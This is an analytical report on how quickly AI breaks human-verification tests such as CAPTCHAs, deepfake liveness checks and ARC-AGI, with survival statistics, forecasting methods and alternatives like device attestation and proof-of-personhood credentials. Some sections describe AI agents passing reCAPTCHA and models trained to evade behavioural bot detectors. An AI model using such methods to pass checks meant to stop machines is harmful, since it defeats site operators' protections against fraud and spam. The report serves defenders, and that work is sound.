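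In 2024, the European standards body CEN published CEN/TS 18099, which sets out how to evaluate whether a system detects injected biometric data. In its 2025 digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4, the US agency NIST tells services that check identity remotely to guard against injected and forged media as well as presentation attacks. Services can also use a secret stored in the device to confirm that a signal comes from a genuine camera (hardware attestation).

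None of this evidence shows how long a liveness check stays valid. ISO/IEC 30107-3 specifies how to test liveness checks and report the results, but leaves the pass mark and any expiry date to certification schemes and buyers. A laboratory's result applies to the version it tested and the attacks it tried on that date. If the vendor updates the software or attackers get a better tool, the buyer can learn less from the same certificate.

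ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, and CEN reviews technical specifications such as CEN/TS 18099 within three. These reviews keep the testing method current but do not re-test any product. Six voice tasks lost most of their value in 13 months, so a buyer who waits for a revised standard before asking for new tests could be relying on a check that no longer works. Firc and colleagues recommend re-evaluating gestures as attack tools change. Renewal would then depend on changes in the tools instead of a fixed schedule, so somebody has to track them, and a certificate should name the ones the laboratory used.

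### Dates and lifetimes

For the tells and voice tasks, the third column gives the first public evidence that they no longer expose fakes reliably. For Google's check, it gives the first report that testers had passed it. A dash means that nobody appears to have recorded the date.

| Sign or check | First public | First evidence against it | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing blinks | June 2018 | October 2018 | under 5 months |
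| Malformed hands | – | March 2023 | – |
| Turned head | August 2022 or earlier | none clear | over 4 years |
| Hand over the face, victim with abundant footage | October 2022 | by May 2024 | 19 months or less |
| Hand over the face, tool using a few photographs | October 2022 | October 2026 | 4 years |
| Six D-CAPTCHA voice tasks | January 2023 | February 2024 | 13 months |
| Ten best *PITCH* voice tasks | February 2024 | none clear | over 2.5 years |
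| Google's hand-gesture check | by 11 June 2026 | by 29 June 2026 | about 3 weeks |

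## What lifetimes do all these cases give when counted together?

Researchers publicly broke half of these tests within about 1.3 years of release, but websites kept using their tests for a median of about 11 years before withdrawing them. The first figure is based on 18 cases and the second on seven, so the plausible ranges are wide. Lifetimes have not clearly become shorter for security tests, though they have for the ARC-AGI puzzles.

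### Which cases count

A case enters the table if it meets four conditions:

- Somebody used or proposed it to tell people, or genuine callers, from machines. ARC-AGI and Agarwal's browser game don't guard anything, so they stay out.
- The release date is certain to within two years. This rules out Wikipedia's test, Facebook's picture test, malformed hands and most of the schemes that Bursztein and colleagues attacked in 2011.
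- Nobody reported a program passing it 1% of the time or more when it came out, leaving aside blind guesses.
- If it has failed, AI was the reason. Google's hand-gesture check accepted a still photograph, so it stays out.

As in the earlier tables, the published break is the first report of a 1% pass rate or, for deepfake signs and voice tasks, the first public evidence against them. A redesign gets its own row only if it has its own dates. If the release date is a range, the lifetime starts at its midpoint. A plus sign marks an unbroken case, and the lifetime shown is its age on 5 December 2026.

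| Case | Family | Release | Published break | Pass rate | Withdrawal | Years to break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EZ-Gimpy at Yahoo | text | 2001 | September 2002 | 80% | 2003–2008 | 1.2 |
| Microsoft (Hotmail) | text | 2002 | April 2008 | 61% | 2008–2011 | 5.8 |
| reCAPTCHA, distorted words | text | May 2007 | December 2009 | 18% | spring 2018 | 2.6 |
| Yahoo, crowded letters | text | March 2008 | October 2008 | 26% | – | 0.6 |
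| ASCII art | text | April 2026 | none | – | – | 0.6+ |
| Asirra | pictures | March 2007 | March 2008 | 10% | after September 2014 | 1.0 |
| reCAPTCHA, picture grid | pictures | December 2014 | March 2016 | 71% | still in use | 1.3 |
| reCAPTCHA, first audio digits | audio | 2007–2008 | 2008 | 58% | audio still in use | 0.8 |
| reCAPTCHA, ten digits | audio | early 2017 | April 2017 | 85% | redesigned by December 2018 | 0.2 |
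| reCAPTCHA, phrases | audio | 2017–2018 | December 2018 | 90% | – | 0.8 |
| aaeCAPTCHA | audio | 2022 | November 2026 | 45% or more | – | 4.4 |
| Yeehaw Junction | audio | 2023 | November 2026 | 45% or more | – | 3.4 |
| IllusionAudio | audio | January 2026 | none | – | – | 0.9+ |
| Missing blinks | signs | June 2018 | October 2018 | – | – | 0.4 |
| Turned head | signs | August 2022 | none clear | – | – | 4.3+ |
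| Hand over the face | signs | October 2022 | by May 2024 | – | – | 1.6 |
| Six D-CAPTCHA voice tasks | signs | January 2023 | February 2024 | – | – | 1.1 |
| Ten best *PITCH* voice tasks | signs | February 2024 | none clear | – | – | 2.8+ |

Interactive puzzles are missing because every set with a known release date failed the third condition. In total, six published tests failed that condition: the single-question test for chatbots, Open CaptchaWorld, Next-Gen CAPTCHAs, HLL, Chong's overlapping voices and the two-task audio test by Bao and colleagues. All six date from 2023 or later, which matters for the trend.

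### The estimate at a constant rate

The simplest estimate assumes that every standing test has the same hazard rate λ, however old it is. A test then survives t years with probability e^(−λt). A test that broke at age t contributes a factor of λe^(−λt) to the probability of the whole record, and a test still standing at age t contributes e^(−λt). The product of these factors is λ^d · e^(−λT), where d is the number of broken tests and T is the sum of the years each test stood. The estimate is the value of λ that makes this product largest, which is d/T.

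Of the 18 tests, 14 have broken, after standing for a combined 25.2 years. The other four add 8.6 years, so the total T is 33.8 years and the hazard rate λ = d/T is 14/33.8, or 0.41 a year. At that rate, a test that is still standing has about a one in three chance of breaking within the next year. The mean life is T/d, or 2.4 years. The median is the age at which e^(−λt) falls to one half, which is 0.69 × T/d, or 1.7 years.

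Leaving out the unbroken tests would lower the mean from 2.4 years to 1.8, because they add years to T but nothing to d.

With only 14 breaks, the 95% range for the median runs from 1.1 to 3.1 years.

### The Kaplan-Meier curve

The constant rate is a strong assumption, since a test could be most vulnerable when it is new and attracts attention, or years later when a new kind of program appears. The Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive, does not need this assumption. When a test breaks at a given age, the method takes the share of tests reaching that age that survived it, and multiplies it by the shares from all breaks at younger ages.

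| Age in years | Standing just before | Broke at this age | Share still standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18 | 1 | 94% |
| 0.4 | 17 | 1 | 89% |
| 0.6 | 16 | 1 | 83% |
| 0.8 | 14 | 2 | 71% |
| 1.0 | 11 | 1 | 65% |
| 1.1 | 10 | 1 | 58% |
| 1.2 | 9 | 1 | 52% |
| 1.3 | 8 | 1 | 45% |
| 1.6 | 7 | 1 | 39% |
| 2.6 | 6 | 1 | 32% |
| 3.4 | 4 | 1 | 24% |
| 4.4 | 2 | 1 | 12% |
| 5.8 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

The ASCII art test has gone unbroken for 0.6 years, so it counts among the 16 tests in the third row. It then leaves the calculation, because nobody knows whether it will last 0.8 years. One of the other tests broke, so the next row has 14. At 0.8 years two of those 14 broke, so the share still unbroken is 83% × 12/14, or 71%.

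The median lifetime is 1.3 years, the first age at which the share falls to half or below, with a 95% range of 0.8 to 3.4 years. The last few rows are weak evidence because they depend on so few tests. The 0% at the bottom means only that Microsoft's test, the last one in the calculation, eventually broke.

The constant-rate curve is close to this one, with 66% of tests still valid after one year, 44% after two and 29% after three, compared with 65%, 39% and 32% here. The eighteen cases therefore give no good reason to reject a constant rate, but they are too few to confirm it.

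### A comparison with software flaws

In 2017 RAND, a US research organisation, applied the same method to zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws unknown to the maker. Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* describes 207 exploits (programs that use such flaws) from a private research group, covering 2002 to 2016. The analysis counted a flaw as dead once it became public, and it included flaws that were still secret.

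| | Software flaws | Security tests |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter gone by | 1.5 years | 0.8 years |
| A quarter left at | 9.5 years | 3.4 years |
| Mean life | 6.9 years | 2.4 years |

The tests broke two to three times as fast as secret flaws became public. That is plausible, since anyone can visit a website and study its test, but somebody has to discover a secret flaw first.

RAND's mean comes from a curve that assumes flaws die at a constant rate. That curve has a quarter of the flaws gone by 2.0 years, but Ablon reports 1.5. Its estimate that a quarter remain at 9.6 years is almost exactly right. Because more flaws died early than the curve implies, a forecaster who used only the mean would overestimate how many survive the first two years.

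### Time to withdrawal

Seven of the tests were in real use and have at least a partial record of when they ended. A redesign does not count as a withdrawal here, so reCAPTCHA's audio is one test. Three withdrawals can be dated: EZ-Gimpy after about 4.5 years, Microsoft's test after about 7.5 and reCAPTCHA's words after 10.8. The first two figures are midpoints because the withdrawal dates are uncertain by several years. The other four tests are counted like unbroken cases, up to the last date they were certainly in use: Yahoo's crowded letters (0.6 years), Asirra (7.5), the picture grid (12.0) and reCAPTCHA's audio (about 18.7).

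Three withdrawals in 61.6 combined years of use give a hazard rate of about 0.05 a year and a median lifetime of 14 years. The range for that median is about 6 to nearly 70 years, so the data barely limit how long it could be. The Kaplan-Meier median is 10.8 years, the age of reCAPTCHA's word test when Google switched it off.

Researchers broke the same seven tests after a median of 1.2 years, so the typical website test was publicly broken for most of the time it was in use. Including Wikipedia's test, which the second condition excludes, would have raised the withdrawal figure, because that test stayed in use for more than 14 years after it was broken.

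### Does the family matter?

| Family | Cases | Broken | Years at risk | Median at a constant rate (95% range) | Kaplan-Meier median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 5 | 4 | 10.8 | 1.9 (0.9–6.9) | 2.6 |
| Pictures | 2 | 2 | 2.3 | 0.8 (0.3–6.6) | 1.0 |
| Audio | 6 | 5 | 10.5 | 1.5 (0.7–4.5) | 0.8 |
| Signs and voice tasks | 5 | 3 | 10.2 | 2.4 (1.0–11.4) | 1.6 |
| All | 18 | 14 | 33.8 | 1.7 (1.1–3.1) | 1.3 |

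The two methods rank the families differently. Deepfake signs last longest if the rate is assumed constant, and text lasts longest on the Kaplan-Meier curve, but the ranges overlap almost completely. For a new picture test, the bottom row is a better starting estimate than the two picture tests.

A much larger sample might not settle the matter. RAND searched 207 cases for features that make a software flaw long-lived or short-lived and found none that was statistically significant. Ablon attributes this to limited data.

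### Are lifetimes shrinking?

Seven of the 18 tests came out between 2001 and 2014, and the other eleven between 2017 and 2026. The last row below adds the six recent tests that programs could already pass at release, each with a lifetime of zero.

| Released | Cases | Broken | Average life, broken tests only | Mean life (T/d) | Kaplan-Meier median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2014 | 7 | 7 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
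| 2017–2026 | 11 | 7 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 2017–2026, with the six | 17 | 13 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

When unbroken tests are included, recent tests have lasted longer than early ones. The difference could easily be chance, since the recent hazard rate could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth of the earlier rate to nearly twice it. Averaging only the broken tests shows lifetimes falling slightly, from 1.9 years to 1.7, but that average is misleading. A test released in January 2026 can't yet have broken after two years, so a list of recent breaks contains mostly short lifetimes whatever the true trend.

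Adding the six tests that failed at release reverses the result again. Whether they belong in the comparison is debatable, because designers now usually run the best available models on a new test before publishing it, so a weak test fails immediately. Nobody ran a strong program against EZ-Gimpy on its first day in 2001, and its lifetime might also have been zero if somebody had. Still, six failures at release in under four years make it hard to argue that new tests are getting safer.

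The ARC-AGI puzzles show a much clearer fall in lifetimes, from 61 months to 13 to 5. The average of the three is 26 months, which is five times the latest figure. The d/T method gives the same mean and a median of 18 months. The method can't account for the order of the lifetimes, so an operator who used it to plan for a fourth version would probably greatly overestimate how long that version would last.

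Each ARC-AGI interval depends on where one puts the expiry point. The second version lasted 13 months if it expired when GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% in April 2026. But AI had matched the average person's 60% before then, since OpenAI listed the previous model, GPT-5.4, at 73.3% in the same announcement. If the puzzles expire when somebody reaches 85% within the competition's tight computing limits, they lasted 20 months. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams did so in the results of 4 December, and the best scored 91.25%. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with four graphics chips, in twelve hours and without internet access.

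The third interval is better supported than it seemed in September. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, below the human baseline, but OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. If the hidden games are about as hard for people as the public ones, the third version expired after five months in either set-up by the average-person standard, which is also the standard used for the first interval. NVIDIA (2026) had reported 100% two weeks earlier, on 21 August, from an agent system built around Claude Opus 5.

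The intervals get shorter whichever of these dates one uses. The second version wasn't easier than the first, either. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need about 300 seconds for a puzzle from the second version and 30 seconds for one from the first. But three intervals in random order would run from longest to shortest one time in six, so the numbers alone are weak evidence of a trend.

### How fast do AI benchmarks saturate?

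Benchmarks provide more cases, and researchers have dated many of them. A benchmark is "saturated" when its scores no longer separate the best systems. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) write in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most saturate within years or even months. *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast transcript from the research group Epoch AI, estimates months for most and a year or two for very good ones.

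The best set of dated lifetimes comes from robotics. Yang, Goh and colleagues (2026) combined 395,092 trials of 44 robot-control programs on four benchmarks in *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* They call a benchmark saturated when the best program is expected to succeed at least half the time on 90% of its tasks. One set of tasks was saturated at release. Four others lasted 7 months, 12 months at most, 16 months and 21 months, and the newest, RoboDojo, was still unsaturated after about four months. Leaving out the set saturated at release, the Kaplan-Meier median is 12 months, close to the 1.3 years for security tests.

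The robot benchmarks don't show lifetimes shrinking either, even though the programs improved quickly. Designers made each new benchmark harder, and between 2023 and 2026 difficulty rose about twice as fast as the average program's ability. Lifetimes may soon start to shrink, though. Since June 2026 the best program has improved about ten times as fast as before, and Yang and colleagues estimate that a benchmark released in July 2027, with difficulty that follows the trend, would last only about eight months. Designers of security tests can't keep raising the difficulty, because people still have to be able to pass.

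Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 language benchmarks and found 29 saturated, meaning that the top five models scored too close together to separate reliably. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, a difference that was not statistically significant.

A single constant rate can't produce those two shares. If the younger benchmarks were a year old on average and 43% of them had saturated, the same rate would saturate about 94% within five years. The benchmarks may be a mixture, with some that saturate almost at once and others that last. Selection may also explain the shares. Akhtar and colleagues kept only benchmarks with up-to-date results, and many of them had to appear in at least five developers' reports, so old benchmarks that everyone had abandoned as too easy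 dropped out of the sample.

Their definition also differs from the ones that matter for security, because models can all be good enough to get past a test and still differ from one another. For example, they list ARC-AGI among the benchmarks that remained unsaturated, although AI had outscored the average person on its first version in December 2024.

### Which way the errors run

The estimates are biased low because researchers write papers about tests they have broken, but rarely about a test that keeps working for eight years. Adding three unreported tests of that kind would raise the constant-rate median from 1.7 years to 2.9. Benchmark records are incomplete too. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) drew on the largest central collection of benchmark results. Its figures, which *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*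 (2026) reproduces, cover 3,765 benchmarks. Only 51% of these had results from three or more dates, so nobody can tell when, or whether, the rest saturated.

Private defeats bias the estimates in the other direction, making lifetimes look too long, because someone may have beaten a test in secret long before the first published break. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out a similar limit in RAND's study, which measured how often flaws became public, while critics of government secrecy mainly worry about how often adversaries find them in secret. Nobody has the count of secret CAPTCHA defeats needed to correct for this.

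The published date can also depend on when someone tried to break the test. Bao and colleagues broke aaeCAPTCHA and Yeehaw Junction in the same study in November 2026, so the tests' lifetimes of 4.4 and 3.4 years may mostly measure how long researchers ignored them. Without those two, the Kaplan-Meier median falls from 1.3 years to 1.2.

Imprecise release dates matter less. The median lifetime is 1.1 years if every uncertain lifetime is set to its shortest possible value, and 1.7 years if every one is set to its longest.

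Recent tests have had little time to fail. Counting them as unbroken corrects for that, but it includes every month up to December 2026 in their lifetimes, even months when nobody attacked them. The *PITCH* tasks, for example, have had no clear re-test since February 2024. If each unbroken test instead counts only up to the last published attempt on it, the median is again 1.2 years.

The ranges are too narrow, because the statistics treat the 18 cases as independent. Five of them are versions of reCAPTCHA, which one company ran for most of that time and which attracted more attackers than any other test. Advances in speech or image recognition also break several tests at about the same time, so the 14 breaks give less information than 14 independent ones would.

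## Why do some tests last longer than others?

The broken tests in the pooled table lasted from about two months to almost six years before their first published break. Four factors could each explain part of that spread: general progress in AI, the effort people put into beating a particular test, how easily a program can learn the task from examples, and how much difficulty human visitors will tolerate. Eighteen cases are too few to separate these causes statistically. Individual cases suggest that effort explains more about when a test breaks than general progress does, and that visitors' tolerance matters mainly for what an operator can do after the break.

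### General progress in AI

If general AI progress determined when tests fail, tests of the same skill would fail at about the same time, whoever ran them. Some did fail that way. Once ordinary speech recognition became good enough, around 2017, it defeated reCAPTCHA's spoken digits and then its spoken phrases within two years. Sivakorn and Gottlieb found that free general models could pass reCAPTCHA sessions with no training for the task, and that someone without technical skills could pass by instructing an ordinary AI assistant in plain language.

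But those free models came out in 2021 and 2023, so somebody could probably have got the same result about three years earlier. Speech recognition was improving for everyone, so progress also can't explain why one audio test lasted under four months and another, aaeCAPTCHA, lasted 4.4 years.

A more capable model isn't always better at a given test. *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a solver that received the correct answer from a simple script, rejected it and lost 20 points. Weaker models accepted the answer they were given. The Claude model that ran out of time on an odd-one-out picture also failed because it doubted itself for too long.

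### Effort aimed at one test

Attackers gain more from beating a test that guards many websites. Ousat and colleagues checked the front pages of 350,174 popular sites and found one of four big bot-detection services on 35,786 of them. reCAPTCHA accounted for 92% and hCaptcha for 3%, so a program that beats reCAPTCHA is useful on about 28 times as many of these sites as one that beats hCaptcha. That may be why only two of the seven solving services they tested offered to solve hCaptcha. The paper also cites an estimate that the solving market is worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year, a range wide enough to suggest that outsiders know little about the market.

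The comment form on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog is at the other extreme. It requires commenters to complete the name of the blog, and still did in October 2026 beneath Schneier (2026), *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs*. The question never changes, so anyone who had read the page once could have written a program to pass it decades ago. A test like this lasts because nobody has bothered to beat it, and it can only stop programs that post to thousands of blogs without adapting to any of them.

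Attackers' effort doesn't fully explain how long a test lasts. Google's picture grid has probably attracted more attackers than any other picture test, yet programs took another 8.5 years after its first published break to match people on it. A test's survival also affects how much it is attacked, because a test that lasts gains customers, as reCAPTCHA gained Digg, and with them more attackers.

### Tasks a program can learn from examples

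Chong argues that if people can label a task in bulk, models will inevitably learn it. By that argument, most CAPTCHAs are learnable by design, because the program that sets and grades the questions can also produce any number of labelled examples.

ASCII art shows that models may not learn a task even when they could. Chong's generator took 0.011 seconds per puzzle, so it could make a million puzzles with answers in about three hours, yet the models of early 2026 almost never passed. Chong argues that this is because such tasks have no commercial use and rarely appear in standard training data. By contrast, car companies were already paying for programs that recognise traffic scenes. How easy it is to label examples therefore affects how quickly a test is beaten once somebody tries, but has little effect before then.

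Programs learn a category more slowly when its members vary in appearance. Salman and Bicakci (2026), in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, trained a picture-recognition program to recognise new kinds of object. With ten training pictures, it recognised 96% of taxis, nearly all of which were yellow saloon cars on streets. With six, it recognised about 48% of boats, which ranged from rowing boats to yachts. The program had fewer pictures of boats to learn from, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of variety. It still suggests that an operator should prefer categories whose members look different from one another, provided that people agree on what belongs.

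A shortage of training recordings protected the voice tasks only briefly. A newer converter overcame six of the nine tasks after 13 months.

### The human limit

An operator can't make a test harder than its least able legitimate user can manage, and the average pass rate doesn't show how often that user fails. Suppose 90% of visitors pass a puzzle 98% of the time, while the other 10%, perhaps because of poor eyesight or an unfamiliar language, pass 70% of the time. The average is 95%. If the operator asks for three puzzles in a row, the first group passes 94% of the time and the second group 34%. The average is still 88%, so the operator may not notice that most of the second group's attempts fail.

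Tests have to stay easy enough for people to pass, which explains why operators run out of responses. Designers of distorted text crowded the letters until people failed along with programs, and then couldn't make the text any harder. But this limit doesn't predict well how long a test lasts. The average person scored 64% on the first version of ARC-AGI and 60% on the second, so the two were about equally close to the human limit, yet the first lasted about five years and the second 13 months at most.

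Operators often get around the limit by offering a fallback, as Google does with its hand check, but the fallback then determines how secure the test is.

### Puzzles chosen because a model failed them

Designers often write many puzzles, try them on a current model and keep the ones it fails. This makes the kept puzzles look harder than they will be for the next model.

Suppose a designer writes 100 puzzles and keeps the 40 that Model A fails. Model B is equally capable and also fails 40 of the 100, but its mistakes are slightly different, so it fails only 28 of the 40 the designer kept. Model C, from the next generation, fails 20 of the 100, including 16 of the 40 kept.

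| Model | Solved, all 100 puzzles | Solved, the 40 kept |
|---|---|---|
| A, used to choose the puzzles | 60% | 0% |
| B, equally capable | 60% | 30% |
| C, next generation | 80% | 60% |

Someone who saw only the kept puzzles would think AI's score had risen from 0% to 60%, but half of the increase came before any model had improved. On the full set, the real gain was 20 points.

A test built on one model's failures holds up better against other models when they share its mistakes. Next-Gen CAPTCHAs kept only puzzle families that Gemini 3 Flash mostly failed, and the five other models, which played no part in the selection, also scored below 6%. Models of the same period evidently fail many of the same puzzles, so the gap between Gemini 3 Flash and the others was small. The gap between current and later models remains, because filtering puzzles against today's model gives no information about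 what the next one will learn.

Luck can also make a test look harder than it is. If a designer tries 20 puzzles from a family and keeps the family when the model solves fewer than 30%, a family that the model solves 40% of the time on average will be kept about one time in eight.

A score near zero can also hide how close a model is to passing. On pictures of ASCII art, Gemini 3 Flash Preview's answers were on average 55% similar to the correct strings, although it almost never got a whole string right. If we treat that, roughly, as a 55% chance of reading each character correctly, the model would get an 11-character string right 0.14% of the time. At 90% per character the pass rate would be 31%, and at 95% it would be 57%. The pass rate would therefore stay near zero through most of the improvement and then rise quickly. Designers could show some of this progress by publishing partial scores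 and results from a model they did not use to choose the puzzles.

### Does frequent renewal help?

Salman and Bicakci simulated a year in which an operator altered its pictures every month to confuse a solver that kept learning. Each change lowered the solver's accuracy, in some months almost to zero. Its accuracy recovered every time, to an average of about 60–64% on the altered pictures.

In that simulation the changes were small alterations to existing pictures, so the result is weak evidence about an operator who invents a new kind of puzzle each month. But it does show that changing a test protects it only for as long as the solver needs to recover. If an operator changes the test every 30 days and attackers need three days to catch up, the test works for three days in 30. To be protected half the time, the operator would have to change it every six days. New pictures are easy to produce,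 but general models may need no time to adapt to them. New kinds of puzzle take longer to beat, but they also take longer to make because somebody has to check that people can solve them.

hCaptcha claims that its challenges have "evolved in lockstep" with AI models, and that in 2026 it regularly sees attack volume fall by 70–90%. This is a seller's figure, and a fall in traffic isn't a machine pass rate, because attackers may simply have moved to an easier website. That still helps the customer who paid for the protection. The claim gets some outside support from Ousat and colleagues, whose browser agents failed hCaptcha's hard puzzles.

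### Judging how an answer was produced

If programs get the right answer as often as people do, a test can instead measure how they reach it. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compares 97 people with three AI agents on 30 short psychology tasks. The agents, built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, made 150 runs between them. One task is to repeat a string of digits. People tend to remember the first and last digits best, so the pattern of their mistakes carries information beyond the score.

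The agents scored about as well as people on 13 of the 30 tasks. On those 13, a program given only the scores could barely tell agents from people, with an average AUC of 55%, but one given details of how each participant worked, such as the order of their clicks, reached 88%. On two picture CAPTCHAs in the set, agents and people were equally accurate but clicked in different patterns.

Rmus and colleagues then tried to close the gap, using text versions of three of the tasks. They measured how often a detector mistook a model's session for a person's.

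| Model | Sessions mistaken for a person's |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agents | 20% or less |
| Centaur, a model trained on over 10 million human choices | 44% |
| Models trained to reproduce the measured features | 66% on average, up to 90.5% |
| The same models, judged on features left out of training | 39% |
| The same models, on a different task | 20% |

AI can therefore learn to imitate human behaviour too, at least when the attacker knows what the detector measures. Changing the task seems to work better here than changing the pictures did in Salman and Bicakci's simulation, since the trained models did no better on a new task than ordinary agents. But Centaur, which was trained on more than 160 experiments, got almost halfway even though it wasn't built to beat any particular detector. Three of the four researchers work for Proof of Human, which sells bot detection. The 97 participants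 came from a single online pool, so the results may not hold for older or disabled visitors.

Commercial systems differ because much of what their sellers describe as behaviour is really identity. reCAPTCHA v3, which gives each visitor a risk score without showing a puzzle, was on two thirds of the sites where Ousat and colleagues found a bot-detection service. Solving services succeeded against it only 23% of the time on average. But the score depended mostly on the visitor's browser and account, and hardly on natural movement. Ordinary customers must be able to have a trusted browser and account without any effort, so attackers can get them too.

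That would explain an odd result from October 2026, when Proof of Human compared rival companies' systems, running 20 trials for each pairing of a bot and a system. Two systems missed most AI agents. reCAPTCHA v3 caught most of the agents but none of the scripted bots that disguised themselves, although the scripts were far less capable. A check on identity would produce this pattern if the agents used unfamiliar browsers and the scripts used convincing ones. The company was testing its competitors, and with only 20 trials, a system that caught nothing could still have a true detection rate as high as about 14%.

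An older test had a different result. In Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*, ChatGPT's agent filled in a sign-up form and got past reCAPTCHA v3. Roundtable's own product, also called Proof of Human, came first in that comparison. Google may have tightened its check since, or the agents and browsers may have differed. The v3 score can change without any visible change to the website, so results for v3 go out of date faster than results for a puzzle.

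### Checks that don't rest on an AI weakness

After GPT-6 Astra finished the browser game *I'm Not a Robot*, 郑 (2026) argued in a Chinese technology report, *Astra 非机器人验证 48 关全通，再见 reCAPTCHA！*, that defences were moving from testing what a visitor can do on a page to checking identity and permission. Three such checks are already in use or in development, and none depends on a task that AI finds hard.

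**Device attestation** uses a secret stored in a phone to show that the phone is genuine. In April 2026 Google introduced a version that asks visitors it finds suspicious to scan a QR code on the website with a phone. The scan proves only that an approved device took part, since a machine can hold a phone up to a screen. Google Cloud nevertheless describes it as proof of human presence that makes automated fraud "economically unviable".

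The cost of passing the check with real phones therefore depends on how many checks Google allows each phone. Suppose a phone costs $50 and lasts a year. At ten checks a day, 1,000 checks would cost about $13.70, several times what solving services charge. At 1,000 a day, they would cost 14 cents. Critics summarised by daily.dev expect farms of cheap phones to defeat the check. They also worry that it will teach people to scan QR codes that criminals could imitate, and that it will tell Google which device visited which site and when.

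The check also excludes some people. Google requires a recent iPhone or iPad system, or an Android device with an up-to-date copy of Google Play Services, its background software. Phones without that software fail by default, according to Android Authority's *Google's next-gen reCAPTCHA system could spell trouble for de-Googled phones* (2026). These include phones running privacy-focused systems such as GrapheneOS, which CyberInsider reports are at the centre of the controversy. Google still offers picture and audio puzzles to people who can't complete the phone check, but attackers can choose those puzzles too.

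**Signed agent identity** is for AI agents that openly identify themselves. Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard that *aCAPTCHA* (2026) cites, lets an agent attach a cryptographic signature to its requests. A website can then confirm which operator's key signed a request, and admit, limit or block that operator. Human visitors sign nothing, so they lose no privacy, but the signatures can't identify them either. A bot posing as a person can leave out the signature, so the website still needs another way to judge unsigned visitors. A valid signature doesn't show that an agent will behave well, and anyone who steals the key can sign as its owner.

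**Proof-of-personhood credentials** certify that the holder is a person, ideally one who can't enrol twice. World, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, issues one called World ID. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) explains that a device called the Orb photographs a person's face and irises to confirm that they are a unique human. On 18 October 2026 World made the credential generally available to Zoom's business customers, so that people on video calls could show they were not deepfakes. Some of the first financial firms to sign up, or their cryptocurrency arms, had also bought World's digital token, so their interest is weak evidence of wider demand.

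Enrolling with World requires a biometric scan, but weakness-based tests raise privacy concerns too. Privacy Guides' *Google Wants to Scan Your Hand for its reCAPTCHA* (2026) objects to the hand check's use of the camera and to reCAPTCHA's heavy reliance on fingerprinting, which recognises visitors by details of their browser. World's credential is also harder to get than a CAPTCHA is to solve. People in more than 150 countries can download the app, but the full proof still requires a visit to an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*.

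A credential shows that somebody enrolled once and that the visitor now controls what that person received, but not that the same person is at the keyboard. Chong makes this point about Privacy Pass, a system of anonymous tokens that people can share with AI agents. Naming the holder would discourage sharing, but it would also let websites track people. World has outlined checks for agents that act on a person's behalf, in which case the visitor using the credential would be a program by design. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes World's tools for banks, which combine credentials with liveness checks. Better fakes could still defeat the liveness checks.

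Workers at CAPTCHA-solving services would all pass a credential check, since they are people. But credentials let a website limit how many accounts each person can open. If it allows one account per credential, a spammer who wants 10,000 accounts has to buy or borrow 10,000 people's credentials, however good the spammer's AI is.

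## How should the expiry of a test now in use be forecast?

An operator can forecast when a test will expire from the lifetimes of earlier tests, the trend in machine pass rates on a similar task, or early signs that AI is gaining the skills needed to pass it. All three methods can mislead, and forecasts of AI scores have more often been too low than too high. If half of similar tests break within a year and the risk of breaking stays constant, a current test has about a 71% chance of lasting another six months and a 25% chance of lasting two years. Both chances are lower if that risk is rising.

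### Starting from past lifetimes

If a test has a median life of one year and a constant hazard rate, its chance of lasting t years is 0.5^t. That gives 71% for six months and 25% for two years. Because the rate is constant, a test that has already lasted three years has the same 71% chance of lasting six more months as a new one.

A one-year median corresponds to a constant hazard rate of 0.69 a year. If the rate instead starts there and doubles every year because AI keeps improving, a test's chance of lasting t years is e^(−(2^t − 1)), which gives 66% for six months and 5% for two years. The median falls from 12 months to about nine. The table also shows the rate of 0.41 a year estimated from the 18 pooled cases.

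| Starting hazard rate | How it changes | Six months | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 a year | constant | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.69 a year | doubles every year | 66% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.41 a year | constant | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| 0.41 a year | doubles every year | 78% | 55% | 17% |

Across the four rows, the chance that a test is still valid after six months ranges from 66% to 81%, while the two-year chance ranges from 5% to 44%. Past lifetimes therefore predict validity fairly well over the next few months but poorly beyond a year.

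A rising rate lowers both figures only if it starts at the level that past tests imply. A forecaster could instead keep the one-year median and assume that the rate starts at zero and grows in proportion to the test's age. The chance that the test stays valid for six months would rise to 84%, and the chance that it stays valid for two years would fall to 6%. That assumption might suit a test that nobody attacks at first, but not one that strong models can try on the day it appears.

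The doubling is only an illustration, since the security tests show no clear trend in lifetimes. The ARC-AGI puzzles do show a trend, and forecasts based on the average of their past lifetimes would have been far too long. This method also treats every test as typical, although some attract far more attackers than others.

### Extending the trend in pass rates

If researchers publish dated scores on a task like the one in the test, an operator can extend the trend to estimate when the test will expire. This works while scores rise steadily, but they often don't.

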